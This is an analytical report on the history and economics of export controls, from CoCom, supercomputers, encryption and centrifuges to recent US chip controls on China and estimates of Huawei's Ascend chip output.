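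The list grew partly because civilian and military technology are hard to separate. In 1976 a Pentagon task force advised the government to control design and manufacturing know-how as well as finished products, which brought many more civilian technologies under suspicion. Presidents Carter and Reagan also tightened controls to punish the Soviet Union for actions such as the invasion of Afghanistan. Members could ask for exceptions, and during the détente of the 1970s they requested thousands a year. The Nixon administration let a US company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped Soviet engineers improve the guidance of their ballistic missiles.

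The worst dispute among the allies followed Poland's declaration of martial law in 1981. Washington imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union and applied them to foreign companies too, including some with contracts for a Soviet pipeline to Western Europe. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." European governments told their companies to ignore the embargo and honour their contracts. The embargo had almost no effect on the Soviet Union.

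In the best-known breach of CoCom's rules, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned company, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, which went to a Leningrad shipyard. Soviet factories had lacked machines accurate enough to make quiet submarine propellers. In 1987, US intelligence analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had become much harder to track. Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests but reconsidered, according to Lind and Mastanduno, after learning that French companies were already selling similar equipment. France defended those sales partly by saying that CoCom "did not work very well".

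The Soviet Union also stole Western technology that it could not buy. The KGB set up Directorate T in 1963 to acquire it. By the early 1980s about a thousand of its agents worldwide worked on this, around sixty of them at the consulate near Silicon Valley. They placed people in Western companies, bribed customs officials and created dummy firms. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that Soviet intelligence operations had obtained about 75 percent of the Soviet Union's militarily significant Western technology.

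Estimates conflict on how far the controls delayed the Soviet Union. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export control work, wrote in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Defense Department later calculated that the lead in microelectronics had been 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and that Soviet acquisition had cut it to four to six by the mid-1980s. The two estimates for the 1970s differ by at least a factor of two, and neither separates the effect of the controls from other causes of the lead. The Defense Department relied on the Farewell documents, which an insider from Directorate T passed to the West. These are good evidence of what Soviet agents collected but weaker evidence of how much it helped Soviet factories. The department also wanted tighter controls at the time, so it had a reason to emphasise the damage.

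In *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, a study from Stanford's Hoover Institution, Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023) doubt that U.S. controls on technology exports to the Soviet Union made much difference. They report that even studies designed to measure the effect found no substantial evidence of one. The Soviet Union lagged behind throughout, although the United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them about ten years later. Levin and colleagues blame central planning for the lag. Managers had quotas to meet, and adopting a new process could make them miss one. The country also often lacked the skills and supporting industries needed to improve on imported machines.

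Other evidence supports this explanation. *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, published by AFSA, the association of American diplomats, reports that Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, but a 1975 survey found many of them unused and 85 percent of design offices still copying drawings by hand. It also gives a reason to think the controls did have an effect, since Moscow lobbied hard against them and would hardly have bothered if they were harmless. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that CoCom, "for all intents and purposes", worked. The economist Philip Hanson, whom Lind and Mastanduno treat as the authority on the subject, thought the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development.

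The disagreement may come partly from looking at different parts of the Soviet economy. The military had priority for money, equipment and talented engineers, so it could use much of the technology that spies obtained, while civilian industry mostly could not. The propellers are good evidence that denial delayed a particular weapon, since Soviet engineers knew what they wanted to make and made it once they had the machines. There is no comparable evidence for Soviet computing as a whole, where better access to technology would not have solved the problems of central planning.

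The controls also cost American exporters an estimated $9.3 billion a year, according to a 1987 National Academy of Sciences report cited in *Export Controls*, a critique of the system.

### Limits on high-performance computers

The same computer can forecast the weather or simulate a nuclear explosion, so computers were among CoCom's most contested items. To control supercomputers, the United States mainly needed Japan's cooperation, because companies in the two countries made nearly all of them. Less powerful computers had far too many sellers to control in this way. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States pressed its allies to restrict even personal computers, which, as *The Economist* observed, anybody could buy "at a thousand different places".

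Regulators measured a computer's power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a forerunner of today's TPP. They repeatedly had to raise their thresholds as ordinary machines became faster.

| Date | MTOPS | What the figure refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s | 12.5 | Level above which a computer needed an export licence |
| Mid-1993 | 200 | Machines with the new Pentium and Alpha chips |
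| September 1993 | 2,000 | New US definition of a supercomputer, up from 195 |
| 1995 | 7,000 | Level below which a Stanford study considered control too expensive |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | New US licensing threshold for countries such as China and Russia |

The first of these thresholds matched a computer with an Intel 486 chip, which was common in 1990. By the summer of 1993, according to Washington Monthly, manufacturers were preparing to mass-produce computers 16 times as powerful. Buyers could also link ordinary machines together, so the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counts a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers as a high-performance computer.

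The government asked outside specialists where to set the limit. Their study, *Building on the Basics* (1995), by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, became much of the basis for the looser rules that President Clinton announced that October. A 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, sets out the premises behind the method. Some important security problems must require computers more powerful than ordinary machines, some countries of concern must be able to work on those problems, and the powerful computers must have features that make them controllable.

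According to the GAO, Congress's audit agency, the 1995 study concluded that controls on computers below 7,000 MTOPS would become steadily less effective and harm the credibility of the whole system. The GAO criticised the study for offering too little evidence that such computers were uncontrollable. The GAO, the Defense Department and the Stanford team continued to argue, and the Senate printed their exchanges with the record of a hearing.

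Historians can date each threshold and compare it with the machines then on sale, but they have no good measure of how long the limits delayed any weapons programme. Raising a threshold does not prove that the control failed, because a rival can keep improving and still remain behind as long as the best machines stay above the threshold, as in Pilz and colleagues' model. The risk is that ordinary products become powerful enough for weapons design. In the early 1990s this happened faster than officials could revise the rules.

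### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The United States treated it as a munition during the Cold War, and in the early 1990s companies could generally export mass-market encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try. American customers could buy products with 128-bit keys, which have too many possible values for anyone to break that way.

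US export controls on encryption software could work only if almost everyone who had a copy cooperated. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program with strong encryption, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and then dropped the case. Supporters later printed PGP's source code in books, which the controls did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to recreate the program.

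American software companies complained that foreign competitors could sell stronger products. The government allowed exports of 56-bit encryption under certain conditions, but in 1998 a civil liberties group broke a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000. In January 2000 the Clinton administration let companies export most retail encryption products with keys of any length after a single technical review.

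US export controls delayed the use of strong encryption by people abroad who accepted the software they were given, but did not keep it from foreigners who looked for it. For years, browsers sold abroad had weak keys. The weakness outlasted the rules, and in 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted export-grade keys, which exposed their visitors to attack. Outsiders know a good deal about this harm because the regulations, court records and software are public, but they know very little about the controls' main benefit because what American intelligence agencies read during those years is mostly secret.

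AI models raise a similar problem, but a company can turn off a model that runs on computers it controls. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the June 2026 order that required Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone. Nobody could have recalled PGP in this way. The history of encryption is therefore a better guide to open-weight models than to models whose weights companies keep private.

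### Gas centrifuges

Less than one percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. A gas centrifuge spins uranium in gaseous form so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 moves towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre a little richer in uranium-235. After passing through many centrifuges in turn, the uranium is rich enough for reactor fuel or, with more passes, for a bomb.

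The main nuclear suppliers coordinate their export controls through the voluntary guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They began to organise in the 1970s, but their arrangements did not become a complete working system until the 1990s. Developing countries object that these controls infringe their treaty right to peaceful nuclear technology. China has sponsored United Nations resolutions making this complaint, although it belongs to the group (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025, *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*).

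A workable centrifuge design was public long before then. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had developed centrifuges while a prisoner in the Soviet Union, described a simple one in a University of Virginia report in July 1960. The US government then classified further work, but copies of the report were already circulating. The head of Iraq's centrifuge programme said he got his copy from an Italian on the original distribution list. Australia's programme began with two people and had no more than six researchers in its first three years.

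Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, concludes that nearly all countries can now build basic centrifuges without foreign help or controlled parts. The basic design dates from the 1960s, and most countries' manufacturing skills have improved greatly since then. Kemp drew on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British studies. The research also included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that fourteen countries succeeded in developing centrifuges with resources that many developing countries could now match. According to Kemp, the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, before the suppliers had finished building their system of controls.

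Others put more weight on foreign help. At an event hosted by Carnegie (2010), Matthew Kroenig and David Albright argued that countries seeking nuclear weapons rarely build programmes without help from other governments, companies or smuggling networks. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) acknowledge in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* that the centrifuge spread this way from the Netherlands to Pakistan and then to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took designs from Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company, and later sold the technology abroad.

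The two arguments are partly compatible. Kemp asks whether a country could build centrifuges without help, while Kroenig and Albright look at what countries seeking weapons actually did. A government capable of building centrifuges may still prefer to buy or steal the technology because that saves time. Nobody knows how long Pakistan would have needed without Khan's stolen designs, so well-enforced controls might still have delayed its program by years.

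Controls also matter more when the machine is advanced. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* explains that Urenco's early centrifuges each produced no more than one separative work unit, the standard measure of enrichment, a year, while later carbon-fibre machines approached 100. Enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 units. A country would therefore need at least 5,000 of the early machines to do it in a year, but only about 50 of the best ones. Without the advanced design, a country can still enrich enough uranium for a bomb, but it needs more time or more machines.

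Libya failed to build a working programme despite extensive foreign help. Kemp attributes its failure, and possibly Iraq's, to weak political and bureaucratic institutions, and accepts that technical barriers can make such weaknesses worse. Most countries that mastered centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. Kemp therefore recommends addressing the fears and ambitions that make governments want one. Peter Jenkins, a former British diplomat, welcomed the argument in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* but doubted that one article would settle a question that had divided specialists since 1945. Kemp's approach would be hard to apply to AI, which Chinese companies want for commercial reasons as well as any military ones.

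### What case comparison can show

Four cases are too few to give a success rate for technology denial, and these four are well known partly because of their failures. The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale caused a scandal and left a long paper trail, but there may be no record of a sale that a company never proposed because it expected a refusal. Kemp's evidence has a similar gap, since it covers only countries that started centrifuge programmes and not any that export controls discouraged from trying. Histories of denial may therefore understate its effectiveness.

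The larger difficulty is that nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls. The closest thing to a test came in 1983. Levin and colleagues point out that the United States gave China more access to advanced technology that year while keeping strict controls on the Soviet Union. China's economy then grew rapidly and the Soviet Union collapsed. But China was also opening its markets and attracting foreign investment, so its success cannot be credited to American technology alone.

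Historical cases are useful mainly for showing how controls weaken. Suppliers undercut one another, thresholds fall behind the market, and a public design cannot be made secret again. Whether the chip controls weaken in the same ways depends on how similar present conditions are to earlier ones, and China differs from the Soviet Union in several important ways.

Trade is the clearest difference from the Cold War. Lind and Mastanduno calculate that the Warsaw Pact countries accounted for at most 10 percent of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China also supplies most of the world's output of several critical minerals and has restricted their export in retaliation for US controls. Allies therefore have more to lose from cooperating with Washington than they did then. They also have no equivalent of CoCom through which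 they can all adopt a rule on the same day, and Chinese companies have used the gaps between different governments' announcements to stockpile equipment.

Advanced chipmaking equipment has fewer suppliers than most of the goods on CoCom's lists. Toshiba had French competitors, but ASML has none in extreme ultraviolet lithography. Washington therefore needs cooperation from only a few allies, rather than from every member as CoCom did, but it needs more from each.

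China's ability to use foreign technology is more disputed. Levin and colleagues saw some of the Soviet Union's weaknesses in China, including poor links between universities and companies. Universities performed only about 7.4 percent of Chinese research and development in 2018. Two years after Levin and colleagues, Lind and Mastanduno emphasised how well Chinese companies absorb the technology they acquire. China makes about 80 percent of the world's exported solar cells and 80 percent of its lithium-ion batteries, and DeepSeek built its R1 model with young graduates of Chinese universities. The later evidence favours Lind and Mastanduno, at least in manufacturing and AI models. CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* adds that close ties between the American and Chinese technology industries make workarounds easier to find than they were for the Soviet Union.

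China's ability to use and develop technology could make the chip controls more effective at first and less effective later. Soviet civilian industry left technology such as photocopiers unused, so denial could not have done it much harm. Chinese developers would use almost any chip they could buy, so losing access harms them more. But they also have better engineers, suppliers and customers than Soviet industry had, which makes it easier for them to develop a replacement.

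## Economic studies of export controls and decoupling

Nobody can observe the Cold War without CoCom, but recent US controls have hit some companies and spared similar ones. Economists use the spared companies to estimate what would have happened to the others. The usual method is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change at affected firms) − (change at unaffected firms)

If revenue grew by 2 percent at firms that lost a customer to export controls and by 10 percent at similar firms that did not, the estimated effect is minus 8 percentage points. The estimate is right only if revenue would have grown at the same rate in both groups without the controls. Subsidies can easily make this assumption false, because governments often subsidize the industries that their rivals restrict.

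This method does not work for a complete break between countries, because no unaffected firms would be left for comparison. Economists instead study such a break by simulating a split into blocs in a model of the world economy.

### Costs to US suppliers

The most detailed study of American companies is *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It examines US suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS had added to the Entity List or one of two related lists. It compares them with US firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers.

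When BIS listed a customer, the supplier's share price fell by an average of 2.5 percent beyond what market movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all 156 suppliers together lost about $130 billion. In the years after a listing, the suppliers' revenue was 8.6 percent lower than it would otherwise have been and their employment was 6.6 percent lower. Their capital spending did not fall significantly.

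The suppliers also gave up business that was still legal, ending 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on the lists and forming at least 60 percent fewer new ones. Crosignani and colleagues suggest the suppliers feared that those customers would resell goods to listed companies or be listed next. After three years, the suppliers had still not made up for the losses with new customers in the United States or allied countries.

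The $130 billion is a fall in the companies' market value, not in their sales. The main revenue and employment estimates leave out 17 of the 156 cases because the customer's first listing was not the one that hurt the supplier's share price most. Leaving them out could make the losses look larger, although Crosignani and colleagues report similar, less precise results when they include every case.

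A bigger concern is that the affected suppliers depended more on China from the start. Chinese companies made up 9.4 percent of their customers, compared with 5.8 percent for the comparison group, so the 2018–2019 trade war may have hurt them more regardless of the lists. The share-price and accounting data also end in 2022, too early to show much about the AI chip controls.

*CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found similar side effects in a case where the trade war with China cannot explain them. After the United States restricted exports to Russia in 2014, affected American firms also exported less of other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell.

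CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no sign that export controls had reduced research by lowering revenue at the 30 companies in a leading index of chip stocks. It used the companies' statements to investors to identify those affected by the 2019 listing of Huawei or the October 2022 chip controls, and compared spending on research and development (R&D) in the two years before and after each event. After the Huawei listing, R&D spending rose by about 30 percent at both affected and unaffected companies. After the 2022 controls, it rose by 68 percent at affected companies and 27 percent at the others.

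The controls are unlikely to have caused that difference. The affected companies sold AI chips and the equipment to make them, and demand for both rose sharply just as the controls began. New subsidies for chipmakers in the United States and allied countries began at about the same time. CSIS also took its list of companies from the index as of September 2024, so it omits any that had shrunk and dropped out by then. R&D clearly did not collapse, but it might have grown faster with full access to China. The result is consistent with that of Crosignani and colleagues, who found a loss of revenue but no significant fall in investment.

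Some of the lost American business may have gone to foreign competitors. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research service, uses monthly trade data from 2017 to August 2024 to compare exports to China of products under new US controls with exports of other products and exports to other countries. US chip exports to China fell by 21 percent. US exports of chipmaking equipment did not change significantly, but other suppliers' equipment exports to China rose by an average of 66 percent, worth about $11.5 billion a year. Equipment exports from the European Union to China more than doubled.

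Here too, other factors could explain much of the increase. China was already building chip factories with state support, and its companies had good reason to stock up before Dutch and Japanese controls took effect. Bonnet and colleagues acknowledge that long-planned industrial policy probably helped expand Chinese production. The trade categories are also too broad to separate AI chips from ordinary processors, so the 21 percent fall does not measure how many AI chips China lost.

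### Innovation by restricted Chinese companies

Critics often argue that export controls cause induced innovation, in which companies develop technology because they can no longer buy it. The most careful test of this claim concerns a 2007 US rule. BIS proposed controls on 77 categories of dual-use goods in 2006, dropped 18 after a review, and applied the rule to the other 59 the following year.

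Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese companies that had imported the controlled goods with companies that had imported only the dropped ones, using a sample of about 10,000 companies from 2000 to 2013. Relative to the comparison group, the affected companies' imports of controlled goods fell by 89.5 percent from the United States and by 55.4 percent from all countries, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. The affected companies' R&D spending rose by 49 percent and their patent applications by 41 percent. Patents unrelated to the controlled goods rose by about as much as patents overall, which suggests the companies were also redesigning their products or moving into new ones.

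The effect was most concentrated among Chinese companies that made the controlled goods and sold to the affected importers. Their patent applications in the controlled technologies rose by 361 percent, from about 0.02 per company a year to about 0.09, so most of these suppliers still filed none in a typical year.

BIS kept controls on the goods with the clearest military value and dropped them on others. The Chinese government may also have been most eager to support the goods that stayed controlled, so its support could explain some of the increase in innovation. Liu and colleagues found no sign that innovation in the two groups was already diverging before 2007. When they matched companies more closely on size, growth and earlier research, the increase in patents remained but the increase in R&D was no longer statistically significant. Private companies accounted for most of the response,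 which makes orders to state-owned companies an unlikely explanation, although private companies can receive subsidies too.

The supplier result is less certain because the records of who sold to whom begin only in 2014. A company that had developed a good replacement by then was more likely to appear as a supplier, which would exaggerate the effect.

Companies on the Entity List face much broader restrictions than those importers did. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) compared 149 of them with unlisted Chinese companies in the same industries. All three work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They estimate that listing reduced revenue by 58 percent and employment by 33 percent on average over five years. The loss of revenue grew from 35 percent after one year to 82 percent after five. Profits and measures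 of solvency did not change significantly, so the listed companies did not seem close to bankruptcy.

These are large effects, but only 149 of the 1,227 listed Chinese firms had enough financial data for the study. A firm needed at least three years of data after its listing, so the sample excludes any that closed soon afterward and may understate the risk that listing poses to a firm's survival. A listed firm can also move its business to a new, unlisted affiliate. Its reported revenue then falls even though the business continues, and Albertson and colleagues could not tell how often this happened.

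Researchers disagree about whether listed companies innovate more. Albertson and colleagues cite several studies that found increases in R&D or patents. Hayakawa and Yang (2025) matched listed companies with similar unlisted ones from 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in R&D, while the listed companies' total assets fell. Patents and R&D measure different things, and a company with less money may file more patents from research it has already paid for.

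Studies agree more about the suppliers of restricted companies. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) used patent citations to trace how technologies depend on one another. According to Han and colleagues' 2026 summary of the paper, sanctioned Chinese companies and those that build on their technology became less profitable and less innovative, while companies in the fields that supply technology to the sanctioned sectors became more productive and did more original research. This fits the findings of Liu and colleagues. A plausible reason is that an export control that cuts a company off from a foreign input also removes a foreign competitor of its Chinese suppliers.

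Han and colleagues also measured decoupling more generally, by how rarely Chinese and American patents cite each other compared with how often they cite patents from their own country. By this measure, the two countries' technology became steadily more integrated after 2000, while China's dependence on American technology peaked in about 2009 and then declined.

An earlier draft, *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling, Innovation, and Firm Performance* (2022), estimates the effects of decoupling on publicly traded companies with patents between 2007 and 2019. If decoupling increased enough to reverse the integration from 2000 to 2019, Chinese companies would file 13.1 percent more patents a year later, but their productivity would be 2.1 percent lower after two to three years. Han and colleagues attribute the lower productivity to "reinventing the wheel". American companies' innovation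 and productivity did not change detectably, although their market value fell.

These figures show only a correlation. The same draft found that when China patents more in a field, that field tends to become more decoupled the following year, so Chinese success may be causing some of the decoupling that appears to produce more patents.

The effects of government support are the hardest to separate from those of the controls. In the draft, Chinese companies in sanctioned sectors gained stock-market value despite modest declines in patents and efficiency, and Han and colleagues thought government help was the likely reason. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a 2025 research poster, found that state-owned companies led the increase in innovation among the competitors and suppliers of listed firms. Liu and colleagues found the opposite for the 2007 rule. The difference suggests that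 the state has played a larger part in the response to recent controls.

China has given its chip industry more support than almost any other. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* cites a $47.5 billion state chip fund set up in May 2024, while US controls were tightening. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes national and provincial programmes for AI chips, materials and lithography, and concludes that the controls have made China's push for self-sufficiency more urgent. If so, some of the subsidies result from the controls, and removing them from the estimate would understate induced innovation. But China had been subsidising its chip industry for years before October 2022, so counting all of the support would overstate it.

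### Rare earths as the mirror case

China's restrictions on technology inputs have also prompted innovation elsewhere. In 2010, during a territorial dispute with Japan, China cut its export quotas for rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and many other products. Laura Alfaro and colleagues (2025) studied the industries that use these metals most. According to Liu and colleagues' summary of the findings, the cuts led to new sources of supply and more innovation in those industries worldwide. Albertson and colleagues add that the same industries outside China exported more.

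This case makes it less likely that Chinese subsidies alone explain induced innovation, since companies in many countries responded. But government funding could still have contributed, because governments that feared losing access to rare earths had reasons to fund research into alternatives. Rare-earth prices also rose sharply for everyone, and higher prices encourage companies to use less of a material whatever caused the increase.

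Advanced chips are also harder to replace than rare earths. A manufacturer can often redesign a product to use less of a metal, and other countries have deposits they can mine. A chip designer that loses access to TSMC needs another foundry with similar machines and experience, which is much harder to create. Alfaro and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that restrictions redirect research, but a poor guide to how quickly China could replace advanced chips.

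### Simulating a world split into blocs

Conventional trade models predict fairly small losses from a split between geopolitical blocs. A country that stops buying from its cheapest supplier buys from a more expensive one, and its income falls once to a lower level. In these models, a company's technology does not depend on its trading partners. Góes and Bekkers argued in a 2022 study for the World Trade Organization that such models omit the most important long-term loss, the know-how that companies gain through trade. They built a model in which ideas spread along with goods.

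The model works as follows:

1. Companies in each country and industry buy inputs from whichever supplier, at home or abroad, offers them most cheaply after trade costs.
2. They get new ideas by combining their own thinking with what they learn from the inputs they buy. Inputs from more productive suppliers lead to better ideas.
3. How much an industry learns from each source depends on how much it spends on each type of input and how much of that input comes from each country.
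4. Better ideas raise productivity, which makes the country's own products a better source of ideas for its customers.
5. When the world splits into blocs, trade between them becomes expensive, and companies switch to suppliers in their own bloc. If those suppliers are less productive, companies learn less from them each year, and productivity grows more slowly.

The model extends earlier work by the economists Francisco Buera and Ezra Oberfield. In a simplified version with one industry, the know-how a country gains in a year is proportional to

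Σ sⱼ^(1−β) × Kⱼ^β

where sⱼ is the share of purchases that come from country *j*, Kⱼ is that country's stock of know-how, and β, between 0 and 1, measures how much new ideas depend on what companies learn from others.

Suppose β is 0.5 and a country with know-how of 1 trades with one that has know-how of 4. If the less advanced country buys half its inputs from the other, its sum is √0.5 × 1 + √0.5 × 2 = 2.12. If it buys only a tenth from there, the sum is 1.58, so it gains know-how 25 percent more slowly. If trade stops, the sum falls to 1 and the country learns less than half as fast. The advanced country's sum also starts at 2.12 but falls only to 2, or about 6 percent, because it had less to learn from its partner.

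Góes and Bekkers simulated a full split between a Western and an Eastern bloc. They estimated long-run real income losses of up to about 12 percent in some regions, with the largest losses in poorer ones. The losses were much smaller when the model left out the spread of ideas.

In 2021, Diego Cerdeiro and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund estimated that technological decoupling could cost many economies about 5 percent of GDP. They also included lost knowledge, along with lost trade and losses from workers moving into less productive industries. The two estimates are not directly comparable because Cerdeiro and colleagues concentrated on high-technology industries, while Góes and Bekkers modeled prohibitively expensive trade between the blocs across the whole economy. Neither scenario resembles the current chip controls, which affect a small part of US-China trade.

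Both estimates depend heavily on how much companies learn from the goods they buy, which nobody can observe directly. If engineers learn mostly from research papers, open-weight models and colleagues who have worked abroad, ending trade in goods would cost less than the models predict. But a real split might also restrict those other sources, which would raise the cost.

The results of Han and colleagues suggest how the simulations could be consistent with the evidence that restricted companies innovate more. Companies that lose access to foreign technology may file more patents while becoming less productive, because part of their research goes into recreating things that already exist.

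Newer models focus on chips. *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), a report for the think tank ITIF, simulates a complete and sudden end to semiconductor trade between the United States and China. American firms would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year and cut their R&D by about 24 percent. Companies in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan, Japan and mainland China would together gain about $71 billion. ITIF argues for keeping chip controls to a minimum, and the scenario goes much further than current policy. The predicted fall in R&D also assumes that research follows revenue closely, which it did not after 2022. When American customers want more AI chips than Nvidia can supply, losing a Chinese sale may cost the company very little.

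A different kind of model reaches the opposite conclusion about overall welfare. According to Crosignani and colleagues, Jin Liu, Martin Rotemberg and Sharon Traiberman (2024) found that comprehensive restrictions on semiconductors could make the United States better off once the model accounts for technology transfers to its competitor. Whether restrictions raise or lower welfare therefore depends partly on whether a rival's progress is a source of useful ideas, a threat to domestic companies, or both.

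### Security benefits and delay

None of these studies measures the security benefit that the controls are mainly meant to produce. The firm-level studies compare changes at affected and unaffected American companies, but a weaker Chinese military would make both groups equally safer, so the benefit cancels out. The simulations measure what people can afford to consume, so a delay in a rival's weapons programme does not count as a gain. Crosignani and colleagues acknowledge that there is no systematic evidence on how the economic losses compare with the gains to national security.

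CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* argues that lost sales are real but that the better measure is how competitive American firms are relative to foreign ones. Assessing that would require knowing how fast Chinese companies would have advanced without controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* warns against guessing this from individual success stories. China came to dominate solar panels and electric cars without comparable export controls, it points out, so progress after a control does not prove that the control caused it.

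Lost revenue, induced innovation and delay can happen together because they affect different companies at different times. An American supplier loses sales as soon as its customer is restricted. The customer has to use worse inputs, often for years. A Chinese supplier gains customers and spends more on research, which may take years to produce a good substitute. Liu and colleagues observed part of this pattern within one group of companies, whose sales fell 3.4 percent while their R&D and patents increased.

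A simple calculation shows how long a delay can last even when a control speeds up innovation. Suppose the best foreign chips improve by 40 percent a year and Chinese chips start a quarter as good. If Chinese chips also improve by 40 percent a year, they never catch up. If a control raises their rate of improvement to 60 percent, they catch up after

ln 4 / ln (1.6 / 1.4) = 10.4 years

In this example, the control causes China to catch up eventually, but companies that depend on Chinese chips still have worse hardware for a decade. If the control raised the rate to 100 percent a year, China would catch up in just under four years. Patent counts cannot show which rate is more accurate, because a company can file hundreds of patents before it can mass-produce a competitive chip.

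## Evidence on China's own chip production

Finished chips are better evidence of Chinese progress than patents. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million chips in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful, so Huawei's output provides less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's.

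### Ascend chips in H100 equivalents

Analysts compare unlike chips by converting them into equivalents of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The H200 has the same processing speed and differs mainly in memory, so totals in H200 equivalents would be the same. The conversion is

H100 equivalents = number of chips × (chip's speed ÷ H100's speed)

The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion, so an Ascend 950 counts as 0.505 of an H100. The older Ascend 910C has no built-in support for 8-bit numbers, so Epoch AI compares the 16-bit speeds of the 910C and the H100 instead. Epoch AI's total implies that a 910C counts as about 0.79 of an H100.

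| Chips produced in 2026 | Memory | Units | H100s per chip | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, no HBM | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.505 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.505 | 40,000 |
| All Ascend | | 1,500,000 | 0.59 | 880,000 |
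| All Nvidia | | 5,900,000 | 3.9 | 23,000,000 |

Chips with foreign HBM provide about 43 percent of Huawei's total, so its output in 2026 overstates what China could make alone.

Other Chinese designers add little to Huawei's output. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produces about 80 percent of Chinese designers' total compute. That would bring the national total to about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, under 5 percent of Nvidia's. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, had 7 percent of shipments in China in the first half of 2026, or roughly 140,000 chips. CSIS describes its Zhenwu 810E as supposedly comparable to Nvidia's H20. If that is true of its processing power, 140,000 of them would equal about 21,000 H100s.

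These conversions use peak speeds, which real workloads never reach. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, so its chips probably fall further below their peak. The gap is smaller for tasks that depend mainly on memory speed, because the 950DT moves data to and from memory half as fast as Nvidia's B300 but has less than a sixth of the B300's peak speed on 4-bit numbers. Huawei also connects 384 chips into one system in its current design and up to 8,192 in the next, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. Connecting more chips can make up for weak ones in a single data centre, but it uses up a limited supply faster.

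### Chipmaking without extreme ultraviolet light

SMIC, China's most advanced foundry, makes a growing share of Huawei's processors. It was due to receive its first extreme ultraviolet machine in 2019, but the Dutch government blocked the sale under American pressure. SMIC instead uses deep ultraviolet machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm) rather than 13.5. One exposure with this light cannot print the finest lines, so SMIC has to divide the pattern for a single layer among several exposures, with extra deposition and etching steps between them.

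This technique, called multipatterning, takes more machine time, so a factory finishes fewer wafers and each one costs more. The exposures must also line up to within a few nanometres, and every added step can introduce defects. Defects lower the yield, the share of dies (the separate pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) that work. If defects fall at random,

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Large dies suffer most, and AI chips need large dies. In Epoch AI's example, a phone chip of 137 square millimetres has a yield of 70 percent. At the same defect rate, a die of 800 square millimetres would have a yield of 12 percent.

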